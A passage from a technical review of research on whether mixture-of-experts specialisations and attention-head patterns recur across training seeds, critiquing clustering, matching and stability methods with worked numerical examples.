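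Adding experts normally adds parameters, and a larger network might specialise differently just because it is larger. To avoid this, Tangtartharakul and Storrs divided the width of each expert by the square root of the number of experts. The parameters in a convolutional layer grow roughly with the square of its width, so the total stayed at about 46 million in all three configurations. However, each expert gets weaker as the number of experts rises. An expert's readout has 128 numbers in models with four experts, 90 in those with eight and 64 in those with sixteen.

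The researchers trained the models by contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised training that uses no labels. With labels, any division of the experts by category might simply have reflected the labels. For each photograph, the researchers made two altered versions, called views, by random cropping, flipping, blurring and colour changes. The training objective rewards similar outputs for two views of the same photograph and different outputs for views of different photographs. They trained each model for 100 passes through 100,000 unlabelled photographs from STL-10, a standard set of small colour images.

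Left alone, a router can end up sending nearly everything to a few experts. The researchers discouraged this by adding random noise to the router's scores during training and by penalising uneven use. The penalty is

0.1 × (standard deviation / mean)²,

calculated over the total weight that each expert receives. If four experts receive totals of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the mean is 25, the standard deviation is 11.2 and the penalty is 0.02. Equal totals give a penalty of 0. The penalty affects how much work each expert gets but not which images it gets, so it doesn't favour any particular division between animals and objects.

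### What the router sends and what the experts respond to

Most of the detailed analysis concerns one example model of each size, so those findings describe single runs. These three models appear to be additional to the thirty in the seed comparison, since the reported total of 115.5 GPU-hours equals 33 runs of 3.5 hours each.

The researchers first looked at routing, using 8,000 held-out STL-10 photographs. Most experts received either mainly animals or mainly inanimate objects, and the images with the highest router scores for a given expert often came from one class. From routing alone, one might conclude that the network had a truck expert and a bird expert.

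They then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert, and measured the strength of each expert's response by the length of its readout vector. The images that produce the strongest responses are the expert's most exciting inputs, a term from neuroscience for the images that drive a neuron hardest. One expert's most exciting inputs in STL-10 were photographs of deer. With a broader set of images, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy pictures full of fine detail, qualities the deer photographs shared.

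Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) describe a similar pattern in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*. Their model learned to reconstruct drawings without class labels. In a version with five active experts, one handled mainly faces and cats, and another handled pencils and similar straight shapes.

The broader set in the deer example was THINGS, a collection of object photographs made for vision research. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built it from a list of about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions. They kept concrete nouns that a photograph could show, then tested whether online workers gave the expected name to a picture of each object. The final collection has 1,854 kinds of object and 26,107 photographs. It leaves out places, such as gardens, and people in particular roles, such as doctors, so an RDM based on it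 cannot show how an expert represents them.

THINGS also comes with data on how people judge the similarity of its objects. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023), Hebart, Contier and colleagues showed 12,340 participants three objects at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out. From 4.70 million such choices they derived 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "long/thin", and gave each object a value of zero or more on every dimension. Because their fitting procedure depended on random starting values, they ran it 72 times and kept the most reliable result.

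Tangtartharakul and Storrs used these dimensions to predict the score that the router gives each expert for an image and how strongly the expert responds to that image. They fitted a linear regression to one photograph of each of the 1,854 objects. In the table, r² is the share of the variance that the regression predicted in photographs left out of the fitting. The table lists the two dimensions with the largest weights.

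| Expert in the four-expert model | r² for routing | Main dimensions for routing | r² for response strength | Main dimensions for response strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | house or furnishing, electronics | 0.144 | electronics, black |
| 1 | 0.531 | animal, powdery or earthy | 0.125 | fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky |
| 2 | 0.538 | house or furnishing, transport | 0.200 | transport, long and thin |
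| 3 | 0.416 | animal, food | 0.144 | animal, body part |

The dimensions predict routing far better than they predict response strength. For some experts, the dimensions that best predict routing also differ from those that best predict response strength. For example, the router favours expert 1 for animals, but fine patterns and spiky textures predict that expert's response strength better than animals do.

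A trained network gives the same response to the same image every time, so noisy measurements cannot explain the low values in the fourth column. The experts must be responding to something the regression cannot capture. This could be visual detail that people ignore when they judge which objects are alike, or a combination of dimensions, such as when an expert responds only to things that are both black and thin. The regression also allows only positive weights, so it can capture what strengthens a response but not what weakens it.

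The gap varies between experts. In the sixteen-expert example model, the value for response strength reached 0.35 for one expert, while the value for routing was only 0.25 for another. The regressions describe only the example models, so they don't show whether the gap recurs with other seeds.

### Experts that separate the same categories

The images an expert responds to most strongly reveal little about how it represents the rest. The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier on each expert's readouts for each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten STL-10 classes, and recorded how accurately it told the two classes apart. They repeated this on THINGS for the 351 possible pairs of 27 broad categories.

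All four experts in the example model separated animate from inanimate categories. They also separated categories within each group, such as two kinds of animal, though less well. The accuracy tables looked very similar across experts, even though the experts' most exciting inputs differed.

The training method is a likely reason. The router can send the two views of a photograph to different experts, and the objective still rewards similar outputs when it does. Tangtartharakul and Storrs note that this pushes the experts towards overlapping representations. To see how often the views are split, they counted the photographs for which both views went to the same pair of experts, averaging over ten runs of each size.

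| Experts per model | Both views sent to the same pair | Expected if every pair is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.3% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 58.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 45.3% | 0.8% |

For more than half of the photographs, the sixteen-expert models sent the two views to different pairs of experts, which had to produce compatible outputs.

These percentages compare how one model routes two views of an image, not how two models route images, so they are not evidence of recurrence. The last column may also understate how often images would go to the same experts by chance. If a four-expert router used only two of the six possible pairs, equally often, two unrelated photographs would go to the same pair half the time. This is plausible because some experts in the four-expert example model did come in pairs that received similar images.

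The experts within one model resemble one another so closely that a high correlation between experts from different runs is not enough to identify them as counterparts.

### Grouping the experts of ten runs

To compare experts across seeds, the researchers again bypassed the router and recorded every expert's readout for the 1,854 THINGS photographs. They computed one Euclidean RDM per expert, then built a second-order matrix of Spearman correlations for each model size. The table gives the number of comparisons in each matrix.

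| Experts per model | Experts in ten runs | Pairs from the same run | Pairs from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 720 |
| 8 | 80 | 280 | 2,880 |
| 16 | 160 | 1,200 | 11,520 |

Every expert processed every image, so each RDM mostly describes images that its expert would not normally process. If a sixteen-expert router spreads the work evenly, each expert handles one image in eight and would receive both images in only about one pair in 64. The other 98% or so of the distances in its RDM involve at least one image that the router would have sent elsewhere. With four experts, the figure is 75%. Two experts could therefore do the same job on the images the router sends them and still have different RDMs.

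The researchers then grouped the experts by average-linkage clustering. This method starts with each expert in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average, until the desired number of clusters remains. The researchers tried every number from 2 to 15 and chose the one with the highest silhouette score, rather than assuming that there should be as many clusters as experts in a model.

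The silhouette score measures how much closer the members of a cluster are to one another than to the nearest other cluster. Teng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, give the formula for a single item as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is the item's average distance from the other members of its own cluster, and b is the smallest of its average distances from the members of each other cluster. An expert with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 has a score of 0.6. A score near 1 means that the item fits its cluster well, a score near 0 means that it lies on a boundary between clusters, and a negative score means that it may belong in another cluster. The score for a whole clustering is the average over all items.

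The experts in the four-expert models grouped best into two clusters. To illustrate each cluster, Tangtartharakul and Storrs picked five of its experts at random and showed the ten THINGS photographs that activated each expert most. The photographs for one cluster were mainly of animate, organic and irregularly textured things, and those for the other were mainly of artificial things with geometric shapes. The same split was the main one in the models with eight and sixteen experts.

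The researchers treat a large cluster as a sign that a pattern recurs reliably and a small one as a sign of a rarer specialisation. But cluster size alone can't show how reliably a pattern recurs across runs. In the sixteen-expert models, a cluster of 80 experts could come from all ten runs or from only five. Experts from the same run share their first three blocks, which could make them similar enough to cluster together. The published plots colour each expert by cluster, not by run, so readers can't tell from them how many runs contribute to each cluster.

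Even a count of the runs with experts in both clusters would be weak evidence. If the 40 experts from the four-expert models were split at random into two clusters of 20, a given run would have at least one expert in each cluster 89% of the time. A better test is whether each run's experts divide evenly between the clusters. Under random assignment, a run would have exactly two experts in each cluster only about 40% of the time, so a two-and-two split in nine or ten of the ten runs would be hard to attribute to chance. The researchers would only need to publish a table of experts by run and cluster to allow this test.

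### How the silhouette score arrives at two

The search started at two clusters because calculating b in the silhouette score requires a second cluster, so the method could not report that there were no separate groups. Yet the score can be high without separate groups. If a large number of experts were spread evenly along a line, from those most responsive to animals to those most responsive to objects, cutting the line in half would give an average silhouette score of 0.63. Cutting it into three equal parts would give 0.59, and four would give 0.57. The procedure would therefore report two clusters even though there was only a gradual change.

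The method can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose every run of a four-expert model contains the same four roles, two concerned with animals and two with objects. Experts with the same role are 0.2 apart, experts with different roles in the same category are 0.3 apart, and experts in different categories are 0.6 apart. With four clusters, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, so the score is 0.33. With two clusters, each expert is 0.2 from nine members of its cluster and 0.3 from the other ten, so a is 0.25, b is 0.6 and the score is 0.58. The method therefore picks two clusters, even though all four roles recur in all ten runs.

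Teng and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations. The score usually identified the right number of clusters when they were well separated and similar in size, but it tended to pick too few when the separation was weak or one cluster was much larger than the rest (in one set of simulations, the largest of three true clusters held 80% of the items). They clustered networks of linked points by another method, so the size of the error may be different for experts, but the same arithmetic applies. Splitting a cluster brings its members closer together but also creates a new cluster nearby, which lowers b.

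Finding two clusters in the sixteen-expert models is therefore not evidence for or against sixteen recurring roles. The analysis does support the claim that experts from different seeds vary mainly along one axis, with animals towards one end and artificial objects towards the other. This axis could also hide finer roles, much as the easy feature hid the hard one in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues.

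It remains unclear how strong that one axis is. A supplementary plot shows the silhouette score for each number of clusters, but the text gives neither those scores nor any of the correlations between experts. If experts on the same side correlated at 0.9 across runs and experts on opposite sides at 0.3, the division would be much stronger than if the figures were 0.9 and 0.85. There is also no null baseline. The obvious one is to put ten untrained models through the same procedure, because similarities between the photographs can produce agreement even between random networks, as Cui and colleagues found. The procedure would return at least two clusters for the untrained models too, so the comparison would need to test whether their score is lower and their clusters are less clearly divided by animacy.

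### What the two groups have in common

The researchers clustered the experts by their RDMs but described the clusters by their most exciting inputs. The two methods measure different things, because experts with identical RDMs can respond most strongly to opposite inputs. The most exciting inputs also came from only ten experts in each configuration, out of 40 in the smallest and 160 in the largest.

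The two measures may be more closely connected in this study than usual, because the researchers chose Euclidean over cosine distance to keep differences in response strength. Suppose expert P responds to every animal with a strength of 3 and to every object with a strength of 1, expert Q does the reverse, and within each expert the responses to any two images are at right angles.

| Distance between | Expert P, Euclidean | Expert Q, Euclidean | Either expert, cosine |
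|---|---|---|---|
| two animals | 4.24 | 1.41 | 1 |
| an animal and an object | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1 |
| two objects | 1.41 | 4.24 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation between the two Euclidean RDMs is −1, so P and Q would land in opposite clusters. Cosine distance does not distinguish them. If real experts resemble P and Q, the two clusters mainly reflect which images each expert responds to most strongly, rather than how it arranges them. This would explain how the experts of one model can separate categories in nearly the same way and still fall into two clusters. Such preferences would still be a form of specialisation, but the result that recurs across seeds would then concern preferences rather than geometry. Repeating the analysis with cosine distance would show whether this is the case.

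A network can distinguish animate from inanimate things without having experts, so the distinction alone is not evidence that experts have divided the work. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) tested VGG-16, an ordinary image classifier without experts. They trained a linear classifier on its final-layer responses to 480 pictures of animals or their parts and 480 pictures of inanimate objects or their parts. The linear classifier told the two apart with 92.2% accuracy. All four experts in the example model could also make this distinction. The sign of a division is that some experts respond more strongly to animate things and others to inanimate things, or that the router sends the two kinds to different experts.

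Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that the split recurs because animacy is the largest source of variation in natural images, so any system trained to tell images apart will learn it. This is plausible, but the split may simply reflect the mix of images they used for training. Six of STL-10's ten labelled classes are animals and the other four are vehicles, and its unlabelled images come from a similar but somewhat broader mix. The most obvious way to divide such a collection in two is into animals and manufactured things. The researchers acknowledge that specialisation probably depends on the training images, and they propose training on a broader collection. If the split weakened or changed there, it would reflect STL-10 more than vision in general.

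"Animate" may also be the wrong name for what the experts detect. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, point out that animate and inanimate things tend to differ in shape, texture and spatial frequency, so it is hard to tell what a visual system is responding to. The expert that seemed to respond to deer but responded more strongly to grainy images is an example. An expert in the "animate" cluster might respond to fur-like texture whether or not the thing is alive, in which case it should respond to a shaggy rug but not to a smooth dolphin.

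Researchers could use better labels without retraining the networks. *THINGSplus*, an extension of the THINGS collection, includes people's ratings of how lively, natural, man-made and able to move the same objects are. Researchers could test whether these ratings predict an expert's responses after accounting for texture and shape. Boger and Firestone showed people images that can be seen as either animate or inanimate while nearly all the lower-level features stay the same, and concluded that human vision represents animacy itself. Researchers could show the experts similar images.

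### Whether two active experts produce two groups

Every model used two experts per image, so the two clusters could be a by-product of that setting. In a four-expert model, each image activates half the experts. If the same experts were always activated together, they would form two fixed pairs, and two clusters would be the expected result.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs reply that the same split predominates with eight and sixteen experts, where the router does not consistently select the same pairs. This answers the simple form of the objection. If fixed pairs were responsible, sixteen experts should form eight pairs, with no reason to fall into two groups. Still, all thirty models had two active experts, so the study can't show what would happen with one or four. If only one were active, it would produce each output alone, and the experts might specialise more narrowly.

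The researchers kept the total size constant, which also limits the conclusion. The experts in their sixteen-expert models are half as wide as those in their four-expert models, whereas developers of large models usually add experts to increase the total number of parameters. Experts with more capacity might develop finer roles, and those roles might recur either more or less reliably.

The comparison across seeds also covers only how the experts respond, not which images the routers send them. Responses and routing agreed poorly within a single model, so routing could recur more closely across seeds than responses do. Testing this requires pairing experts from different runs and comparing their routing. *PRISM* (2026) did this for a vision model with several layers of experts, by comparing how often the router chose each expert for each of the other vision models that served as its teachers.

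## Routing and one-to-one matching of experts across runs

A researcher can compare routing across runs without RDMs by recording which inputs each expert receives. The researcher still has to match the experts, unless the network's design prevents them from swapping roles between runs.

### Experts of different sizes

In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) built a network of this kind to study how brain regions organise into pathways. It has three layers, each with a router and three experts: a recurrent network with 32 units, a recurrent network with 16 units, and a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. Each router gives every expert in its layer some weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network learned 82 short tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, such as reporting a stimulus after a waiting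 period.

Permutation symmetry holds only between experts of the same size. The weights of a 32-unit expert don't fit into a 16-unit expert, so the two cannot swap roles. "The large expert in layer 2" therefore refers to the same part in every run, without matching the experts first.

Fixing the identity of the experts does not fix their roles. If both recurrent experts can learn an easy task, ordinary training has little reason to prefer either, and the seed may decide. To find out how far it does, Cook and colleagues gave each task a score for the amount of computation that the router assigns to it:

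score = Σ wⱼsⱼ², averaged over the task's time steps.

Here wⱼ is the weight of expert j and sⱼ is its number of units, which is 0 for the skip connection. If a layer gives 31% of the weight to the skip connection, 43% to the small expert and 26% to the large one, the layer contributes 0.43 × 16² + 0.26 × 32² = 376.3. The task's score is the sum of the contributions from all three layers. Each run produces a list of 82 scores. Routing consistency is the correlation between the lists of two runs, averaged over all pairs of 20 runs.

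| How the networks learned | Routing consistency |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 |
| With a routing cost | 0.15 |
| With a routing cost scaled by task performance | 0.71 |
| With the scaled cost and expert dropout | 0.51 |

The numbering of the experts therefore cannot explain the 0.03. But the ordinary networks used fairly similar mixtures of experts for different tasks, so there may have been little specialisation to recur across runs.

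### The routing cost and expert dropout

The routing cost penalises the network for using its larger experts by adding the score, multiplied by 0.00001, to the error that training tries to reduce. The network could reduce a fixed penalty by skipping every expert before it had learned anything, so Cook and colleagues divided the penalty by the network's current error on the task. With a score of 376.3, the penalty is 0.004 when the error is 1 and 0.38 when the error is 0.01. The network can therefore use its large experts freely while it learns a hard task, and the pressure to use smaller ones grows as its error falls.

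Expert dropout also addresses another problem, which is that in networks trained without it, routing weights were a poor guide to which experts a task needed. When Cook and colleagues blocked every expert with a weight below 2.5% in these networks, accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 16%. An expert's contribution is its weight times its output, so an expert with a tiny weight can still matter if its output is large.

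Expert dropout randomly switches off experts with low weights during training. The probability is

p = 0.8 × (1 − w/0.1)

for a weight w below 0.1, and 0 for any higher weight. An expert with a weight of 0.05 is therefore off 40% of the time. Networks trained in this way lost only about 10 percentage points when Cook and colleagues blocked their low-weight experts, although they were also less accurate to begin with, at about 86%.

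Dropout lowered routing consistency from 0.71 to 0.51, but 0.51 is the more useful figure for specialisation because routing weights better indicate which experts a network needs when it has dropout.

### Agreement about effort, not about experts

Both figures measure whether runs agree on how much computation a task gets, not whether they use the same experts for it. Two runs could therefore have a routing consistency of 1 and still send every task along a different route. For example, a task has a score of 256 if it uses the small expert at full weight in one layer and skips the other two, whichever layer that is. It has the same score if it uses the large expert at 25% weight in one layer and skips everything else.

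The routing loss also penalises this score, so training pushes it as low as each task allows. The scores may therefore be similar across runs mainly because harder tasks get higher scores in every run. Cook and colleagues found evidence that the score tracks difficulty. In the final networks, it was higher for tasks that a separate recurrent network needed more training steps to learn, while ordinary networks showed no such relation. A stricter test would correlate all nine routing weights across runs, which is possible here because the experts keep their identities from run to run.

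Removing experts gives better evidence of their roles. With the largest expert in every layer disabled, the final networks still performed the simplest tasks accurately but lost much of their accuracy on difficult ones. Ordinary networks fell to near chance on all tasks. The large experts had therefore learned to handle difficult tasks, but this role follows from their size and from a loss term designed to reserve them for tasks that need them. The experiment supports the claim that roles can recur if the experts differ and training rewards using the difference. It provides little evidence about most mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are equal in size.

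### Matching experts by their teachers

The experts in *PRISM* are interchangeable, so comparing runs requires matching experts between them. The model is a vision transformer that learns to imitate three larger teacher models. CLIP learned to connect images with text, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and SAM learned to outline objects. Four of the vision transformer's layers contain 15 ordinary experts each, and the router selects three of them for each image patch. Each training step uses one randomly chosen teacher, and the router receives both the patch and that teacher's identity.

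For each layer and seed, *PRISM* counts how often the router selects each expert under each of three teachers. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to reorder the experts in every other run to match the first. After this alignment, the router selects the same groups of experts for the same teachers across seeds. The groups are sharply divided in the early and middle layers, but teachers share more experts in the deepest layer. *PRISM* attributes this sharing to greater overlap between the teachers' high-level representations.

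Measurements during a single training run fit this description. Three pairs of teachers and four layers give twelve places where two teachers could use the same expert. The two teachers shared no experts in four of these places early in training, and in seven by the middle of training. DINOv2 and SAM still shared experts in the deepest layer at the end.

The evidence across seeds is weaker than the evidence within one run. It consists of heatmaps that look alike, with no measure of how closely they agree and no estimate of how much agreement to expect by chance.

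### How much agreement the matching creates

Much of the agreement between matched experts could arise by chance. Suppose every run has five experts that favour CLIP, five that favour DINOv2 and five that favour SAM. These equal counts guarantee that the Hungarian algorithm can pair all 15 experts in one run with experts in another that favour the same teacher, even if the paired experts have nothing else in common.

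The result is less extreme if each expert's favourite teacher is random, because the number of experts per teacher varies between runs. Two unrelated runs would agree on about 5 of the 15 favourites before matching and about 12 after it, so their heatmaps would then look quite similar.

The alignment is therefore weak evidence that the same experts recur across runs. The heatmaps are better evidence that each run divides its experts by teacher, and of how sharp the division is in each layer and how many experts each teacher uses, because none of these depends on the order of the experts.

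Testing the matched pairs on new images would not help much, because each expert's three frequencies would probably be similar on any large set of photographs. A more informative test would match the experts by teacher and then check something else, such as whether two matched experts receive the same image patches when CLIP is the teacher.

A division by teacher is also easier to repeat than the division between animals and objects in the ten-seed study, because *PRISM* gives its router the label of the category into which it is expected to sort each input, and the whole design is meant to keep conflicting teachers apart. The router in the ten-seed study received only the image.

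### What the starting weights decide

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studied what determines which of several equal experts takes which role, using networks small enough for every role to be visible. The input is a list of numbers called features, most of which are zero. The router sends the list to one expert, which has to compress it into a few units and then reconstruct it. Some features are more important to learn because errors on them count for more.

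An expert has fewer units than there are features, so it can't represent them all separately. It may represent a feature in a direction of its own or in superposition, where the directions of several features overlap and the features interfere with one another.

Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights by hand in networks with 20 features and four experts. They tried three arrangements.

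- Each expert started with a single feature. It ended up representing that feature cleanly, and no other.
- The first expert started with the five most important features, the next expert with the following five, and so on. The first expert represented four of its five cleanly. The others represented none of theirs cleanly.
- Each expert started with five features chosen at random. It represented only the most important one or few of them cleanly.

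The data determine which features are worth representing cleanly, and the starting weights determine which features compete for the same expert.

This competition could produce differences between runs that no reordering of experts can remove. Suppose, as a simplification, that every expert keeps only the most important of the five features it starts with. The four most important features overall are all kept only if they start in four different experts, which happens in about 13% of random arrangements. Otherwise, at least two of them start in the same expert, which keeps only one, and a less important feature gets a clean representation in another expert. When two runs keep different sets of features, even the best one-to-one matching pairs some experts that do different things.

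In a larger experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 200 networks with 100 features and ten experts each. Half began with Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing random starting weights, and half with a "k-hot" router, which assigns each expert a set of features at the start. The table counts the experts by the number of features they represented cleanly.

| Clean features | Experts with random start (of 1,000) | Experts with assigned features (of 1,000) |
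|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 56 |

Experts averaged 0.71 clean features after a random start and 1.01 when they started with assigned features. Routing also matched the experts' features more closely after an assigned start. When an input's only active feature was the single clean feature of an expert, the router sent it to that expert 67% of the time after a random start and 100% after an assigned one.

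These numbers are totals over all the networks, and they show that the starting scheme changes what kind of experts training produces. Chaudhari and colleagues did not match experts between runs, so the totals don't measure how often a particular role recurs.

In one small comparison, three networks with the same architecture, each with two features and three experts, started training from different weights. One sent every input to a single expert and had a reconstruction error of 0.08. Another sent a small share of inputs to a second expert and had an error of 0.04, while the third used all three experts and had an error of 0.025. In this case, the starting weights determined whether a network divided the work at all, and the networks that divided it more performed better. Collapse onto one expert is less likely in real networks, which have far more features and experts and are usually trained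 with a penalty for uneven use.

### Blending separately trained experts

Nobody can read off the roles of experts in a language model as easily as in these toy networks. An indirect test is whether matched experts from two runs can be averaged without damage. Tran and colleagues measure the damage by the loss barrier. If A and B are the weights of two models and L is the error, the barrier is the largest value of

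L(tA + (1 − t)B) − [tL(A) + (1 − t)L(B)]

for any t between 0 and 1. Suppose two models have errors of 3.0 and 3.2, and the model halfway between them has an error of 3.15. The average of the two errors is 3.1, so the halfway model is 0.05 worse than expected. If the barrier is close to zero, every blend of the two models works about as well as the models themselves.

Tran and colleagues aligned the experts and the units inside them, then found low-error paths between vision models and between GPT-2 language models, including some with eight experts in a layer. They found these paths whether the routers used every expert or selected two.

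The alignment of the experts is better evidence about routing than the barrier is. One of the two alignment methods compares only the router weights, after subtracting their average over all experts, because adding the same amount to every expert's score does not change the routing. Among the 24 possible orders of the experts in the four-expert vision models, the order this method chose had an average rank between 2.6 and 4.2, depending on the layer and the dataset, while a random choice would average 12.5. Experts that matched across runs therefore had similar router weights, which suggests that their routers would favour similar inputs.

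However, these models were not fully independent. Tran and colleagues took a pretrained network, replaced one feed-forward layer (or, in some experiments, all of them) with a randomly initialised layer of experts, and trained only the new part. When they replaced one layer, the routers in all the runs received the same hidden states, so a given direction had the same meaning in every run. This isn't true of networks trained separately from the beginning. Most of the language-model comparisons also used only three runs per configuration.

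A low barrier does not prove that two matched experts have the same speciality, either. In a transformer, information also flows around the feed-forward layers, so a network may tolerate a poor blend in one of them. Tran and colleagues found that connectivity was less pronounced in the last layer, where replacement had less influence on the result. They compared weights and errors, but not which words or images each expert received.

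### Equal quality from different routing

Experiments with language models suggest that a model can perform well with many different divisions of labour among its experts, so two equally good runs need not share the same one. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Their router compresses a token's hidden state to 64 numbers, compares these with 64 learned numbers for each expert, and selects the experts that match most closely.

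They trained five layouts of this router from three seeds each and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. One layout, for example, selects twelve experts at once, while another selects four in each of three rounds, recalculating the route after each. They also trained single runs with other kinds of routing.

| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router with about five times as many routing parameters | 32.76 |
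| Five learned layouts, 15 runs | 33.93 to 34.72 |
| Fixed at random | 35.03 |
| Fixed by a rule based on position | 36.04 |

The five layouts were statistically equivalent to within about one point of perplexity, though six of the ten pairs differed by a small but detectable amount.

Switching off all the experts in one model raised its perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, so the result doesn't mean that the experts were unimportant. They seem to adapt to whatever inputs they receive. A random, untrained routing rule was only about one point worse than the best of the five learned layouts. Training may therefore put little pressure on a router to find any particular division of the inputs, so different seeds could settle on different ones.

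Equal quality is compatible with recurrence and removes only one argument for expecting it. Ternovtsii and Bilak also limit their claim to small language models, and in Chaudhari's toy networks the division did affect the error.

### Experts in a language model trained from two seeds

Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared experts across seeds directly. For each expert, they listed the 20 words that its output points towards most strongly, then found the expert in the other run with the most similar list. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The average overlap was 0.15 (about five shared words out of 20) for the layout that selects twelve experts at once and 0.13 for the layout with three rounds.

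The observed overlap is roughly five times the chance level, although the reported chance level of about 0.0003 implies a factor of 500. That figure is the overlap expected between two random lists from a vocabulary of 32,000, but each expert was matched to the best of 1,024 candidates. Among that many random lists, the best match will nearly always share at least one word, for an overlap of about 0.03. The real factor could be lower than five, because some words may appear in the lists of many experts. This is also a semi-matching, so several experts can share the same best match.

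The experts' output weights, compared directly, were no more similar than random vectors. The best match averaged a cosine similarity of 0.107, against 0.116 expected by chance. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the two runs learn overlapping functions with entirely different weights.

This comparison is weak evidence because the two models don't share a set of axes. Reordering the hidden-state dimensions throughout a language model, along with all the connected weights, doesn't change the function it computes, but its weight vectors no longer resemble the originals. Two models that compute the same function could therefore score at chance. Tran and colleagues could compare weights more directly because their runs shared a pretrained network.

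The word lists don't have this problem, since both models use the same vocabulary. They are modest evidence that some roles partly recur in a small language model retrained from a new seed. However, they describe the experts' outputs, not which words the routers send to them.

### How hidden states limit the division

A standard router has only the hidden state to go on, so its choices depend on the geometry of the layer before it. If the score of expert i is sᵢ(h) = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, then for any two hidden states h and h′,

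|sᵢ(h) − sᵢ(h′)| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h − h′‖.

The router gives nearly the same scores to tokens with nearly the same hidden state, so it usually sends them to the same experts, except close to a boundary. Some of the experts' apparent specialisation is therefore already present in the layers before them. In early experiments, Ternovtsii and Bilak gave the router extra learned directions for steering tokens from one round to the next. Consistent with this account, the extra directions made little difference once the attention layers had processed the tokens.

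A recurring geometry limits how a router can divide its inputs but doesn't determine the division. In the earlier example, a mouse, a horse, a truck and a teacup lie at the corners of a square, in that order. A linear router that sends each image to one of two experts can separate the animals from the objects or the large things from the small ones. It can't send the mouse and the truck to one expert and the horse and the teacup to the other, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The choice between the two possible even divisions depends on the seed.

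Researchers can compare how two runs divide inputs among experts without matching the experts. For every pair of inputs, they record whether each run sends both to the same expert, then count the pairs on which the runs agree. Suppose the inputs are a mouse, a horse, a teacup and a truck. If one run separates animals from objects and the other separates large from small, they agree on only two of the six pairs, because both separate the mouse from the truck and the horse from the teacup. Renumbering the experts does not change this count. The count needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, because with many experts each run separates most pairs, so even unrelated runs would often agree.

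The square is a special case because its two permitted divisions are equally natural. If one difference between the inputs is much larger than the rest, as the difference between animals and vehicles may be in STL-10, most seeds might produce the same first division. For finer divisions, several differences are more likely to be similar in size, so the starting weights could matter more.

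## Attention heads in retrained language models

Language models without experts still divide work among their attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and the tokens before it, then collects information from them in proportion to those weights and passes it on. All the heads in a layer process every token, so they differ largely in which tokens they attend to. For example, one head may attend to the previous token and another to an earlier occurrence of the same word.

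Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models to find out how far such patterns recur. The models came in 26 configurations.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Configurations | Runs of each | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 | 8 or 16 | 24 | 50 | 2 billion tokens |
| 12 (GPT-2-small) | 12 | 2 | 5 | 9 billion tokens |

The 24 smaller configurations combine each depth and number of heads with a choice of attention layers alone or attention and feed-forward layers, and a choice of training with Adam or AdamW, two versions of a standard method.

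### From attention matrices to a stability score

A head's attention weights on one prompt form a matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to. Like RDMs, the attention matrices of two runs can be compared cell by cell. Bali and colleagues score each head of one run, called the anchor, in four steps.

1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt, write out each head's attention matrix as one long list, and compute the cosine similarity between the lists.
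2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do this for every head in the same layer of the other run, and keep only the highest average.
4. Repeat with all the other runs, and average the results.

As a formula, the stability of head h is

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, j),

where N is the number of runs, n goes through the other runs, j goes through the heads in the same layer of run n, and s is the average similarity from step 2. Suppose a head's average similarities to the four heads in run B are 0.50, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and its best match in run C scores 0.75. Its stability over these two runs is the average of 0.85 and 0.75, which is 0.80.

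The main results use one run per configuration as the anchor. Using each of the 50 runs as the anchor in turn would have shown whether the chosen one was typical.

### Middle layers agree least

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, about 0.70 in the fifth, and higher again in the last layers. Deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The 12-layer models were also trained on a larger dataset from a different source, so comparing the models with 2, 4 and 8 layers gives clearer evidence about the effect of depth.

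A role might recur in a neighbouring layer, where step 3 would miss it, so Bali and colleagues compared each head with the heads in every layer of the other run. Scores rose only slightly. Most of the best matches were still at a similar depth, though heads in the middle layers had more of their best matches in neighbouring layers. Movement between layers therefore explains little of the dip.

Stability fell sharply with prompt length when the researchers cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the effect may come from the stability score itself.

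### What unrelated heads can score

A token can't attend to later tokens, a restriction known as causal masking, and this forces some agreement between any two heads. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that always attends to the first token. On the prompt "The cat sat", they do the following:

| Token | Previous-token head attends to | First-token head attends to |
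|---|---|---|
| The | The | The |
| cat | The | The |
| sat | cat | The |

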